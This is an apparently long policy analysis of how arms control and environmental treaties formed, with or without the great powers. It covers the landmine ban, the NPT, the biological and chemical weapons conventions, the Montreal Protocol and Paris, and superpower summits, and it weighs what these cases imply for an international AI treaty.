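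Canada invited these governments to Ottawa that October. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although formal negotiations had not begun and the great powers had not agreed to hold any. Austria wrote the draft. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States joined late and asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

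On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the coalition that campaigns for the ban. The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any countries, and entered into force on 1 March 1999. Once the negotiators had left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), no single great power could block the treaty. It did have some powerful support, since Britain and France, both nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council, joined.

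### Mines after the treaty

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles they promised to destroy, about 3.6 million mines between them, and both are at least 15 years past their deadlines.

ICBL-CMC also estimates that countries outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and may now hold fewer than 50 million. Most of this fall comes from a change in the figure for China. The campaign once put China's stockpile at 110 million, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. It is unclear how much of the difference is mines that China destroyed and how much is mines that never existed, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks that the treaty influenced countries outside it.

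The production figures are more reliable. Thirty-six members have stopped making antipersonnel mines, and so have Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, which are not members. Twelve other countries outside the treaty remain on the campaign's list of producers, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively making or developing mines.

The trade in mines has changed the most. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, formally suspended their exports. From 1999 until November 2024, the campaign for a ban never conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines from one state to another. The treaty does not fully explain the decline, because the United States suspended its exports in 1992 and the trade had largely stopped by the mid-1990s. The campaign may have contributed as much as the treaty itself.

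Land mine casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, according to earlier editions of the survey, and then rose again. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, or 19 a day, 84% of them civilians. Myanmar had the most, followed by Syria, and neither country belongs to the treaty. In Syria, people are returning to mined land after the war.

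These totals also include people hurt by homemade mines and unexploded shells. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused only about a quarter of the casualties. The recent rise is therefore poor evidence that members are violating the treaty, but it shows how little the treaty protects civilians from governments and armed groups that never accepted it.

### The United States outside the treaty

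American forces used 117,634 landmines of various kinds in the 1991 Gulf War, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. Since then, they are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, while special operations troops waited for a helicopter (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The United States was still one of the three largest funders of mine clearance and related work in 2024.

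American policy has changed much more often than American practice. According to the Stimson Center, a US think tank, President Obama ended the production of antipersonnel mines in 2014 and banned their use outside the Korean Peninsula. Trump cancelled these limits in 2020, and the White House argued that they could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". Biden restored most of them in 2022 and said he wanted the country to join the treaty eventually. But in November 2024 he approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which, as a member of the treaty, had promised never to acquire them.

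In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the limits again. An interim policy from the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, allows American forces to use mines anywhere. Regional commanders can authorise their use in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, called mines a "force multiplier" that helps troops hold off a larger enemy. But the policy keeps the ban on mines that stay active indefinitely. All American mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables them.

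A few months later, the United States was at war with Iran. Reports from there in March 2026 identified American anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover (CBS News). Aircraft often scatter these from dispensers that also hold antipersonnel mines, but The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of antipersonnel mines in the images. If American forces left them out, they followed the main rule of a treaty the United States had rejected, just after their government had stopped requiring them to. Photographs from one area can't prove that they did, and commanders may have had no use for antipersonnel mines there.

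### The countries that left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. The five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026 and were the first in the treaty's history, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

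Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which does not allow members to suspend it or to withdraw during a war. There are signs that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines, and Ukrainian groups have described on social media how they use 3D printers to make mines for drones to drop.

The treaty still has 162 members, because Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined while the five were leaving. But the countries that left are among those most likely to have to fight off an invasion, so their departure is a better indication of the treaty's strength than the membership total. All five had supported the annual UN resolution in favour of the treaty and condemned Russia for laying mines in Ukraine. ICBL-CMC complains that the reaction from other members was "relatively muted". Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

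### Cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases

Three other treaties went ahead without the United States, with quite different results.

| Treaty | Members | Main absentees | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Israel, Iran | Members destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 179 million bomblets |
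| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all NATO members | No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 192 | United States; Canada left in 2012 | Countries with binding targets cut emissions at home but imported more goods whose production caused emissions |

The convention on cluster munitions followed the example of the mine ban. These weapons scatter bomblets over a wide area, and unexploded ones remain there like mines. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States last used them in Yemen in 2009, but it has kept its stockpiles and the right to use them. It had planned to stop using the less reliable types by 2019, but the first Trump administration postponed this indefinitely. From 2023 the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2026 Iran fired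 them at Israel (Human Rights Watch). The convention seems to have influenced countries outside it less than the mine ban did, and Lithuania left it in March 2025.

The nuclear ban has had the least effect on weapons. A UN conference adopted it by 122 votes to 1, and it entered into force in 2021. But none of its members had nuclear weapons to give up, and the governments that have them regard them as vital to their security. The ban's supporters hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons over several decades, so it may be too early to call it a failure.

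The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had a more demanding participation clause than the mine ban. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of these emissions, so the protocol could still take effect after the US refused to ratify it in 2001, but only if almost every other large emitter joined. Russia, with about 17%, could decide whether the protocol took effect, and it did not ratify until late 2004.

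China ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but as a developing country it had no limit on its emissions. Supporters of an AI treaty would therefore need China and the United States to accept limits as well as sign. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated that binding targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but found no change in the emissions caused by what it consumed, because it imported more. A limit on AI training in some countries could have a similar result if companies moved their data centres abroad.

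### Research on treaties without the great powers

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower examined whether such treaties work by comparing the Mine Ban Treaty with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. According to a review by Birdsall (2018), the book focuses more on what happened after the treaties were created than on how governments created them. It follows how countries inside and outside each treaty behaved, and whether they came to accept its rules as a standard of proper conduct.

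Bower found that the mine ban had partly changed the behaviour of several countries outside it, some of which now say they support an eventual complete ban. The court had less influence. It makes greater demands on national sovereignty and relies more on governments' resources, so powerful states can obstruct it more easily. Bower's 2012 dissertation on the same two cases, *Norm development without the great powers*, defends the choice that Axworthy and his allies made in Oslo, arguing that a strict treaty with gaps in its membership can do more to spread a norm than a weaker one that the great powers endorse from the start.

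The American memo of December 2025 fits Bower's account rather well. Hegseth wanted more freedom to use mines but still limited how long they stay active, and he presented the limit as protection for civilians. He also relied on the 1996 protocol, which the United States has accepted. Bower had warned that countries outside the treaty use other legal rules to justify keeping some mines.

*Cooperating without America* (2009), edited by Stefan Brem and Kendall Stiles, collects case studies of "non-hegemonic regimes" in several fields. These are international rules that states develop without the leadership of the dominant power. Such rules should be rare if Kindleberger was right that cooperation needs a single leader. There are many, which is good evidence against the strongest version of his theory. It is much weaker evidence that the rules achieve their aims, as the contrast between the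 mine ban and the nuclear ban shows.

### Whether states ban only what they no longer need

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these findings and still doubt that the treaties caused the changes. Perhaps governments gave up mines because they no longer had much use for them, and the countries that still needed mines didn't join. In that case, the destruction of 55 million mines would be evidence only that many armies had old stock.

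Statements from several commanders support this. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said his country did without antipersonnel mines because there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". Finland's military said in 2022 that it did not see mines as a critical capability. American restraint is also easy to explain without the treaty, since the United States spent most of the years after 2002 fighting insurgents, with control of the air and little risk of a ground invasion.

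Finland stayed out of the mine ban treaty for years because its defence plans relied on mines, then joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. The treaty, or a wish to align with the rest of the European Union, probably persuaded Finland to find other ways to defend its border. This suggests that a weapon can become unnecessary after a country has promised to do without it.

The withdrawals also pose a problem for sceptics who think military need alone determines whether countries stay in a treaty. The armies of Latvia and Estonia had each advised, less than 15 months before their ministers' statement, that there was no need to leave. Their governments may have wanted to reassure voters or deter Russia. This is little comfort to supporters of treaties, since it means fear can undo a ban even when the generals do not ask for the weapon back.

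The mine ban probably made it easier for countries to give up a weapon of moderate value, and more embarrassing for others to use or sell it. It did not stop Russia from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and nothing in these four treaties' history suggests that a treaty can make a great power give up something it considers vital.

### Whether the same approach could work for AI

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have often hoped to repeat the Ottawa process, but these weapons are becoming more useful, whereas mines were becoming less useful. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target can still attack. An army that expects jamming has a stronger reason to keep this ability than most armies had to keep mines in 1997.

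Victims of autonomous weapons would also be harder to identify than victims of mines. Mines injure farmers and children years after a war ends, and survivors have campaigned in person for the ban. A person hit by a drone may never learn whether a human or a computer chose the target, and the wreckage may not reveal it. The problem is greater for frontier AI, because the catastrophe a treaty would prevent has not happened. Campaigners would have to rely on predictions, or on smaller incidents such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026.

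Armies could replace autonomous weapons with similar weapons whose targets are chosen by a human. These may be good enough for many tasks, though probably not for shooting down a large swarm of drones in seconds. Businesses could keep using existing AI models in place of new frontier models. This would meet much of the ordinary demand, but existing models would be a poor substitute for a government that wanted a lasting lead over its rival.

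Objects that everyone can recognise, such as mines, are the easiest to stigmatise. Autonomy is harder to stigmatise because it is often software, and an update could add it to a drone without changing how the drone looks. Frontier AI is harder still, because the same model might help both a doctor and a weapons designer. Narrower bans have a better chance, because many people would be repelled by a machine that hunts human beings, or one that can launch nuclear missiles, whatever they think of AI in general.

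Each country that gave up landmines made some land safer, and rules for autonomous weapons could also do some good before every country joined. A ban on dangerous frontier AI systems probably could not, because its success would depend largely on the least cooperative country. On present evidence, a treaty modelled on the mine ban might restrain some military uses of AI but would do little to slow frontier development in the United States or China.

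Battlefield results could change this judgement for weapons. If drones under human control performed nearly as well as autonomous ones against jamming and swarms, armies would give up less by accepting a ban. If they did much worse, the nuclear ban would be the closer precedent. Comparing exports and military purchases by countries outside a treaty before and after it took effect would also help, since outsiders changed their behaviour most clearly in the mine trade.

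For frontier AI, the equivalent test would be whether American or Chinese developers held back a profitable system because of rules that their own governments had rejected. A company might do this to keep access to a large foreign market. The evidence would be much stronger if the company kept holding the system back when it feared losing its lead.

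## Treaties that began as a deal between rival great powers

The mine ban spread without the great powers, but it did not restrain them where they considered a weapon vital. Some treaties with even more members began as a private deal between the United States and a rival. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's head, Thomas Greminger, cites nuclear proliferation, climate change and the ozone layer as threats that states with opposed world views have tackled together. Past treaties support his point that rivals can agree, but it is harder to show that other countries joined because the rivals had agreed. One government that helped write a ban also secretly broke it for about two decades.

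### An offer that Moscow refused

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its UN delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules could not use a veto to avoid punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

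Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. In December a UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. They also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. In 2026, Chinese critics made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan.

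A fairer offer might also have failed, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. But the plan's failure is good evidence that a large majority cannot make up for the absence of a great power that can build the weapon itself.

### How Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The idea of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons owed much to Ireland, a small country that campaigned for one at the UN. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed Ireland's proposal. The United States had voted against an earlier version the year before, according to the U.S. State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history.

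Negotiations then made little progress for years because of a dispute over West Germany. Washington wanted to keep open the option of a nuclear force owned jointly by NATO allies. Moscow feared that this would give West Germans some control over nuclear weapons.

The two sides worked on a solution privately in the autumn of 1966. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he had not discussed the talks with the Soviet Union's allies, and he insisted on complete discretion. The Americans offered to promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which would rule out the shared force. The Soviet Union accepted that NATO allies could still discuss nuclear strategy and have American weapons on their territory.

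On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee of eighteen nations in Geneva. They submitted separate copies because Moscow did not want a joint document. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

Other countries then changed the text. The August draft mentioned nuclear disarmament only in its preamble and was to last indefinitely. The final treaty of 1968 obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament, and it initially ran for 25 years. The two superpowers had settled the central terms, but they had to make concessions to get other countries to sign.

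Many countries also wanted more than the treaty offered. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) explains that the superpowers added separate deals because a single offer generous enough for the most reluctant country would have given the others more than they needed to join. The treaty alone was enough for countries like Mexico and Senegal. NATO members and Eastern European countries also had a superpower's promise of nuclear protection.

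When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying an unfinished reactor there and promised to keep American troops in the country. The sale fell through. Countries that still refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced limits on nuclear supplies.

The superpowers went ahead with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without France and China, which both joined in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

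### Whether the superpowers' deal made the difference

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to explain why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed both superpowers. In their model, most countries would rather have no bomb if their neighbours have none either, so they join willingly. A few want one regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion is practical only if such countries are rare. The superpowers must also act together, because neither wants to restrain its own friends while its rival arms others.

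Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents from the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They think the superpowers could have pushed for it in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting some allies have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much less obedient.

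The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this last point in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted stability in Europe because each could now destroy the other. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help balance China.

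If Nuti is right, the treaty is a less encouraging precedent for AI. The United States and China have no obvious equivalent of West Germany, meaning a third country whose AI they would both go to great lengths to stop. Their closest common threats may be an AI system that nobody controls and terrorists who use AI. Gheorghe (2019) also argues, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, that suppliers of nuclear technology find it harder to jointly restrict exports when several great powers compete. Chip suppliers might have the same difficulty.

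Researchers have also tested statistically whether the treaty works. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen earlier studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have little reason to refuse.

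Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. They used each country's estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty as a guide to how much it wanted nuclear weapons, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. In a given year, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

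This is the most credible statistical estimate so far, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. But governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions, so two countries that look alike in the data may want different things. These hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, though. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of membership in the treaty, not whether the superpowers had to write it.

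### A ban that one of its authors broke

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. He could do this because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons first, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts in Geneva.

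The superpowers' draft of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was weaker than Britain's. It dropped an explicit ban on using biological weapons and a provision letting the UN investigate alleged attacks. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. Other countries received promises of scientific cooperation and further talks on chemical weapons, and the convention set no penalty for staying out. About 190 states have joined.

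The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

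Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans could not easily prove otherwise.

The superpowers agreed on the text within months, partly because neither had to open its laboratories. Washington and Beijing might be tempted to do the same for AI, with each promising not to build dangerous systems and neither having to argue about access to data centres. Nearly every country might join such a treaty, but it could still fail to stop the country most able to break it.

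### Chemical weapons

Diplomats in Geneva worked on a chemical weapons treaty throughout the 1980s. On 1 June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making these weapons, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, and allow inspections. Both countries planned to keep a small reserve until enough other countries with chemical weapons had joined the wider treaty.

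Many governments objected to another treaty with different rules for the superpowers, and in May 1991 President Bush dropped the US plan to keep a reserve of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, requires all members to destroy their entire stocks and accept inspections. The 1990 US-Soviet accord never entered into force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect after any 65 countries had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in late 1996, so the treaty would take effect the following April with or without the United States. The US Senate gave its consent five days before the treaty took effect. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Russia, which had the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons, ratified in November 1997.

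The superpowers' deal helped the Chemical Weapons Convention because it showed that the two countries with the largest stocks were willing to destroy most of them. But other countries made the final terms stricter and were ready to begin without either power. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

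### The ozone layer and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed no deal between military rivals. The United States pushed hardest among the large economies for cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It worked closely with Canada and the Nordic countries against a reluctant European Community. American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit their country far more than they cost, even if no other country made them. The United States therefore came close to being the single leader Kindleberger described, a country that gains enough to act alone.

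The Montreal Protocol gave other countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Developing countries had ten extra years to make cuts, and in 1990 members created a fund to help them pay. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The protocol now covers every country, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

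The United States and China made a deal before the Paris climate agreement. After months of private talks, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their plans together in Beijing in November 2014, five years after the Copenhagen summit had failed to produce a treaty. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. They also agreed on wording to address the oldest dispute in climate diplomacy, how much more rich countries should do than poor ones. Countries' duties, they said, would differ "in light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement of 2015 uses the same words.

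Other countries could set their own targets, and poorer ones could expect financial help. Those that stayed out or missed their targets faced no penalty. This made the agreement easy to join, and nearly every country did. American negotiators had one "shall" changed to "should" at the last minute so that Obama could join without Senate approval. The text mentions a limit of 1.5°C largely because small island states campaigned for it.

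The US–China announcement probably made a wide climate agreement much easier to reach, but it did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. Trump withdrew in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Most other countries stayed in the agreement both times.

These treaties also gave the great powers different amounts of control over when they began.

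| Treaty | What it needed to start | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | About 190 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same three and 19 others | About 190 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 members with two thirds of world consumption | 198 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 193 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 members with 55% of world emissions | About 195, without the United States |

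Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention named great powers that had to ratify before the treaty could take effect. A treaty can therefore attract almost every country without such a clause, though the Montreal and Paris thresholds for taking effect required many of the largest economies to join.

### Whether AI have-nots would accept an unequal treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and requires all others to do without. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed". Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko privately told US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the treaty was discriminatory and that they should simply admit it. Gromyko also refused inspections of Soviet nuclear facilities.

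In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, US President Johnson (1967) publicly answered the objection by arguing that the issue was no longer who had nuclear weapons but whether nations would "prevent a bad situation from becoming worse". Most countries seem to have found this good enough, because each gained from its neighbours' restraint. Even Argentina joined in 1995. The five recognised nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain much less well, since they still have thousands of warheads.

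Countries that agreed not to build frontier AI would give up more than countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations, but the same frontier AI model might help a country's hospitals, factories and army. If only American and Chinese companies could build such models, other countries would have to accept permanent economic dependence as well as military weakness.

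The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be fairer in one respect, because its limits on training would apply to the United States and China too. Those two countries would still start with most of the chips, the best models and the only seats on the council.

The have-nots might also find it easier to refuse. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union controlled the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, so other countries had little choice but to accept their conditions. The United States and China do not jointly control the supply of chips. They would need help from countries like the Netherlands and South Korea, which could ask for a seat on the council or guaranteed access to existing models in return.

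A time limit might help too. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, which gave the states without nuclear weapons a chance to demand more progress on disarmament. Those states agreed to make the treaty permanent and lost much of that leverage. An AI treaty that expired every ten years would keep pressure on its sponsors, but it would also give them regular chances to leave.

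### Cases that could separate leading from joining

The great powers both led and joined most of these treaties, so we cannot tell whether their leading or their joining mattered more. We can learn more from treaties that other countries wrote and great powers joined later, and from deals between rivals that other countries did not follow.

Great powers can accept binding limits that other countries wrote. In February 1967, Latin American countries signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. Mexico led the negotiations. In a protocol to the treaty, nuclear-armed states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. By 1979 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all ratified the protocol. They gave up little by doing so, because none of them had much reason to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons.

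In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It never became a treaty, partly because Sweden and others also wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations. In 1975 the two governments had submitted identical drafts of a ban on changing the environment as a weapon of war, for example by altering the weather. That ban became a treaty, but fewer than 80 states have joined it. A deal between rivals does not bring in other countries by itself, especially when they see little benefit in it.

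Neither kind of case closely resembles an agreement on frontier AI, which would restrict a technology that both powers consider decisive. The chemical weapons treaty probably comes closest, because the superpowers accepted final terms that were stricter than their own deal. But by then the Cold War was ending and neither army relied heavily on chemical weapons. A treaty that made rivals give up something they valued highly, on terms written by others, would be much stronger evidence that the great powers need only join rather than make a deal first.

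## How summits have started treaty negotiations, and why some did not

Even when two rivals both want a deal, their diplomats can rarely make the first large concession, because they work from instructions that several ministries have approved. A president or party leader can change those instructions, which is the main reason to hope that a summit, a meeting of heads of state or government, will achieve something ordinary diplomacy has not.

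Leaders can also link issues that different ministries handle. In 1971, for example, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, held up talks on the status of Berlin to pressure Moscow over missiles, as Garrity and Mahan recount in *Nixon and Arms Control*. Leaders can choose a negotiator whom the other side trusts. The date of their next meeting also gives officials a deadline. A leader who appears in public with a rival signals at home that compromise is acceptable, as Obama and Xi did on climate in 2014.

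None of this produces a treaty text. After the leaders go home, their diplomats need a negotiating mandate, and the two governments have to agree on the subject, appoint teams that will keep meeting and set a date for the first session. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going when they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both see some value in it.

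### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. By the spring of 1960 they still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), their leaders might have decided both points at a summit in Paris that May, but the chance disappeared when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before the meeting. A summit between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 only made relations worse.

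On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all nuclear tests. The other still allowed underground tests, so it didn't need inspectors to tell them apart from earthquakes. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the talks for that agency, recalls that hardly anyone in Washington thought Moscow would accept the limited version.

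Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The crisis showed them that their messages travelled too slowly, Lawfare explains, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. They later used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. But the hotline did not commit either government to negotiate. American officials announced a similar line for AI incidents before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, but that summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

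The leaders revived the test ban talks by letter. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least eight. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted, and Kennedy announced the talks in a speech on 10 June.

Few American officials knew about the decision beforehand, according to *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a formerly secret 1963 account published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. By 13 June Kennedy had chosen Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, as his negotiator. That day officials discussed four possible agreements, including a non-aggression pact, and spent the most time on a pact against spreading nuclear weapons. Harriman was not optimistic, and said that if they expected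 Moscow to refuse, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda.

On 2 July, Khrushchev set the scope of the talks by publicly offering to ban all tests except those underground. When he met Harriman and his British colleague on 15 July, he withdrew his earlier offer of inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the three governments signed it on 5 August and that the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

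Kennedy and Khrushchev did not meet that year. They had to make the decisions themselves, but they could do so by letter, and their envoys could work quickly because a draft already existed.

### From Glassboro to the arms agreements of 1972

In January 1967 President Johnson sent a new ambassador to Moscow to propose talks on limiting nuclear missiles and the systems meant to shoot them down. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said he was willing, but no talks followed. That June, Kosygin came to New York for a UN session on the war in the Middle East, and the two leaders hastily arranged to meet at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey.

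Johnson wanted Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, to begin talks with Soviet officials. On 25 June he asked Kosygin three times for a time and place, but Kosygin gave neither, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin thought the main problem was offensive missiles, not missile defences, and wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first.

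Read probably wrote this summary after a White House meeting in February 1968, where officials discussed what Kosygin had agreed to at Glassboro. If a summit has started negotiations, officials should not have to check, eight months later, what the other side agreed to.

Kosygin agreed to talks in June 1968, and on 20 August he proposed starting them in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce on 21 August that Johnson would visit Leningrad. But the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, and the White House postponed the announcement, according to the Office of the Historian. The strategic arms limitation talks, known as SALT, did not open until 17 November 1969, in Helsinki, when Nixon was president.

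A year later the talks had stalled. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first, while Nixon also wanted to halt the growth of the Soviet missile force. Kissinger took the dispute to a secret channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971 he offered a deal on defences if Moscow stopped building new long-range missiles. Neither the US secretary of state nor the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, knew about the channel. On 20 May Nixon announced that the two governments had agreed to work on both subjects. A year later he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements at a summit in Moscow.

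The secrecy let Nixon avoid a fight within his own government, but it made the deal harder to carry out. Garrity and Mahan, who studied Nixon's secret White House recordings, write that Soviet negotiators soon proposed finishing the treaty on defences before discussing the freeze on missiles. Kissinger thought he had already ruled that out. He and Dobrynin had also left open which weapons the freeze would cover.

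The Glassboro summit may still have helped. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), it was the first time the Americans had made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences. Kosygin was unconvinced, but by December 1970 his government wanted to start with a treaty limiting them. This change of position might also have come from the American plan for up to twelve missile defence sites, which gave Moscow a new reason to want limits.

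### Reykjavik and the missile treaty of 1987

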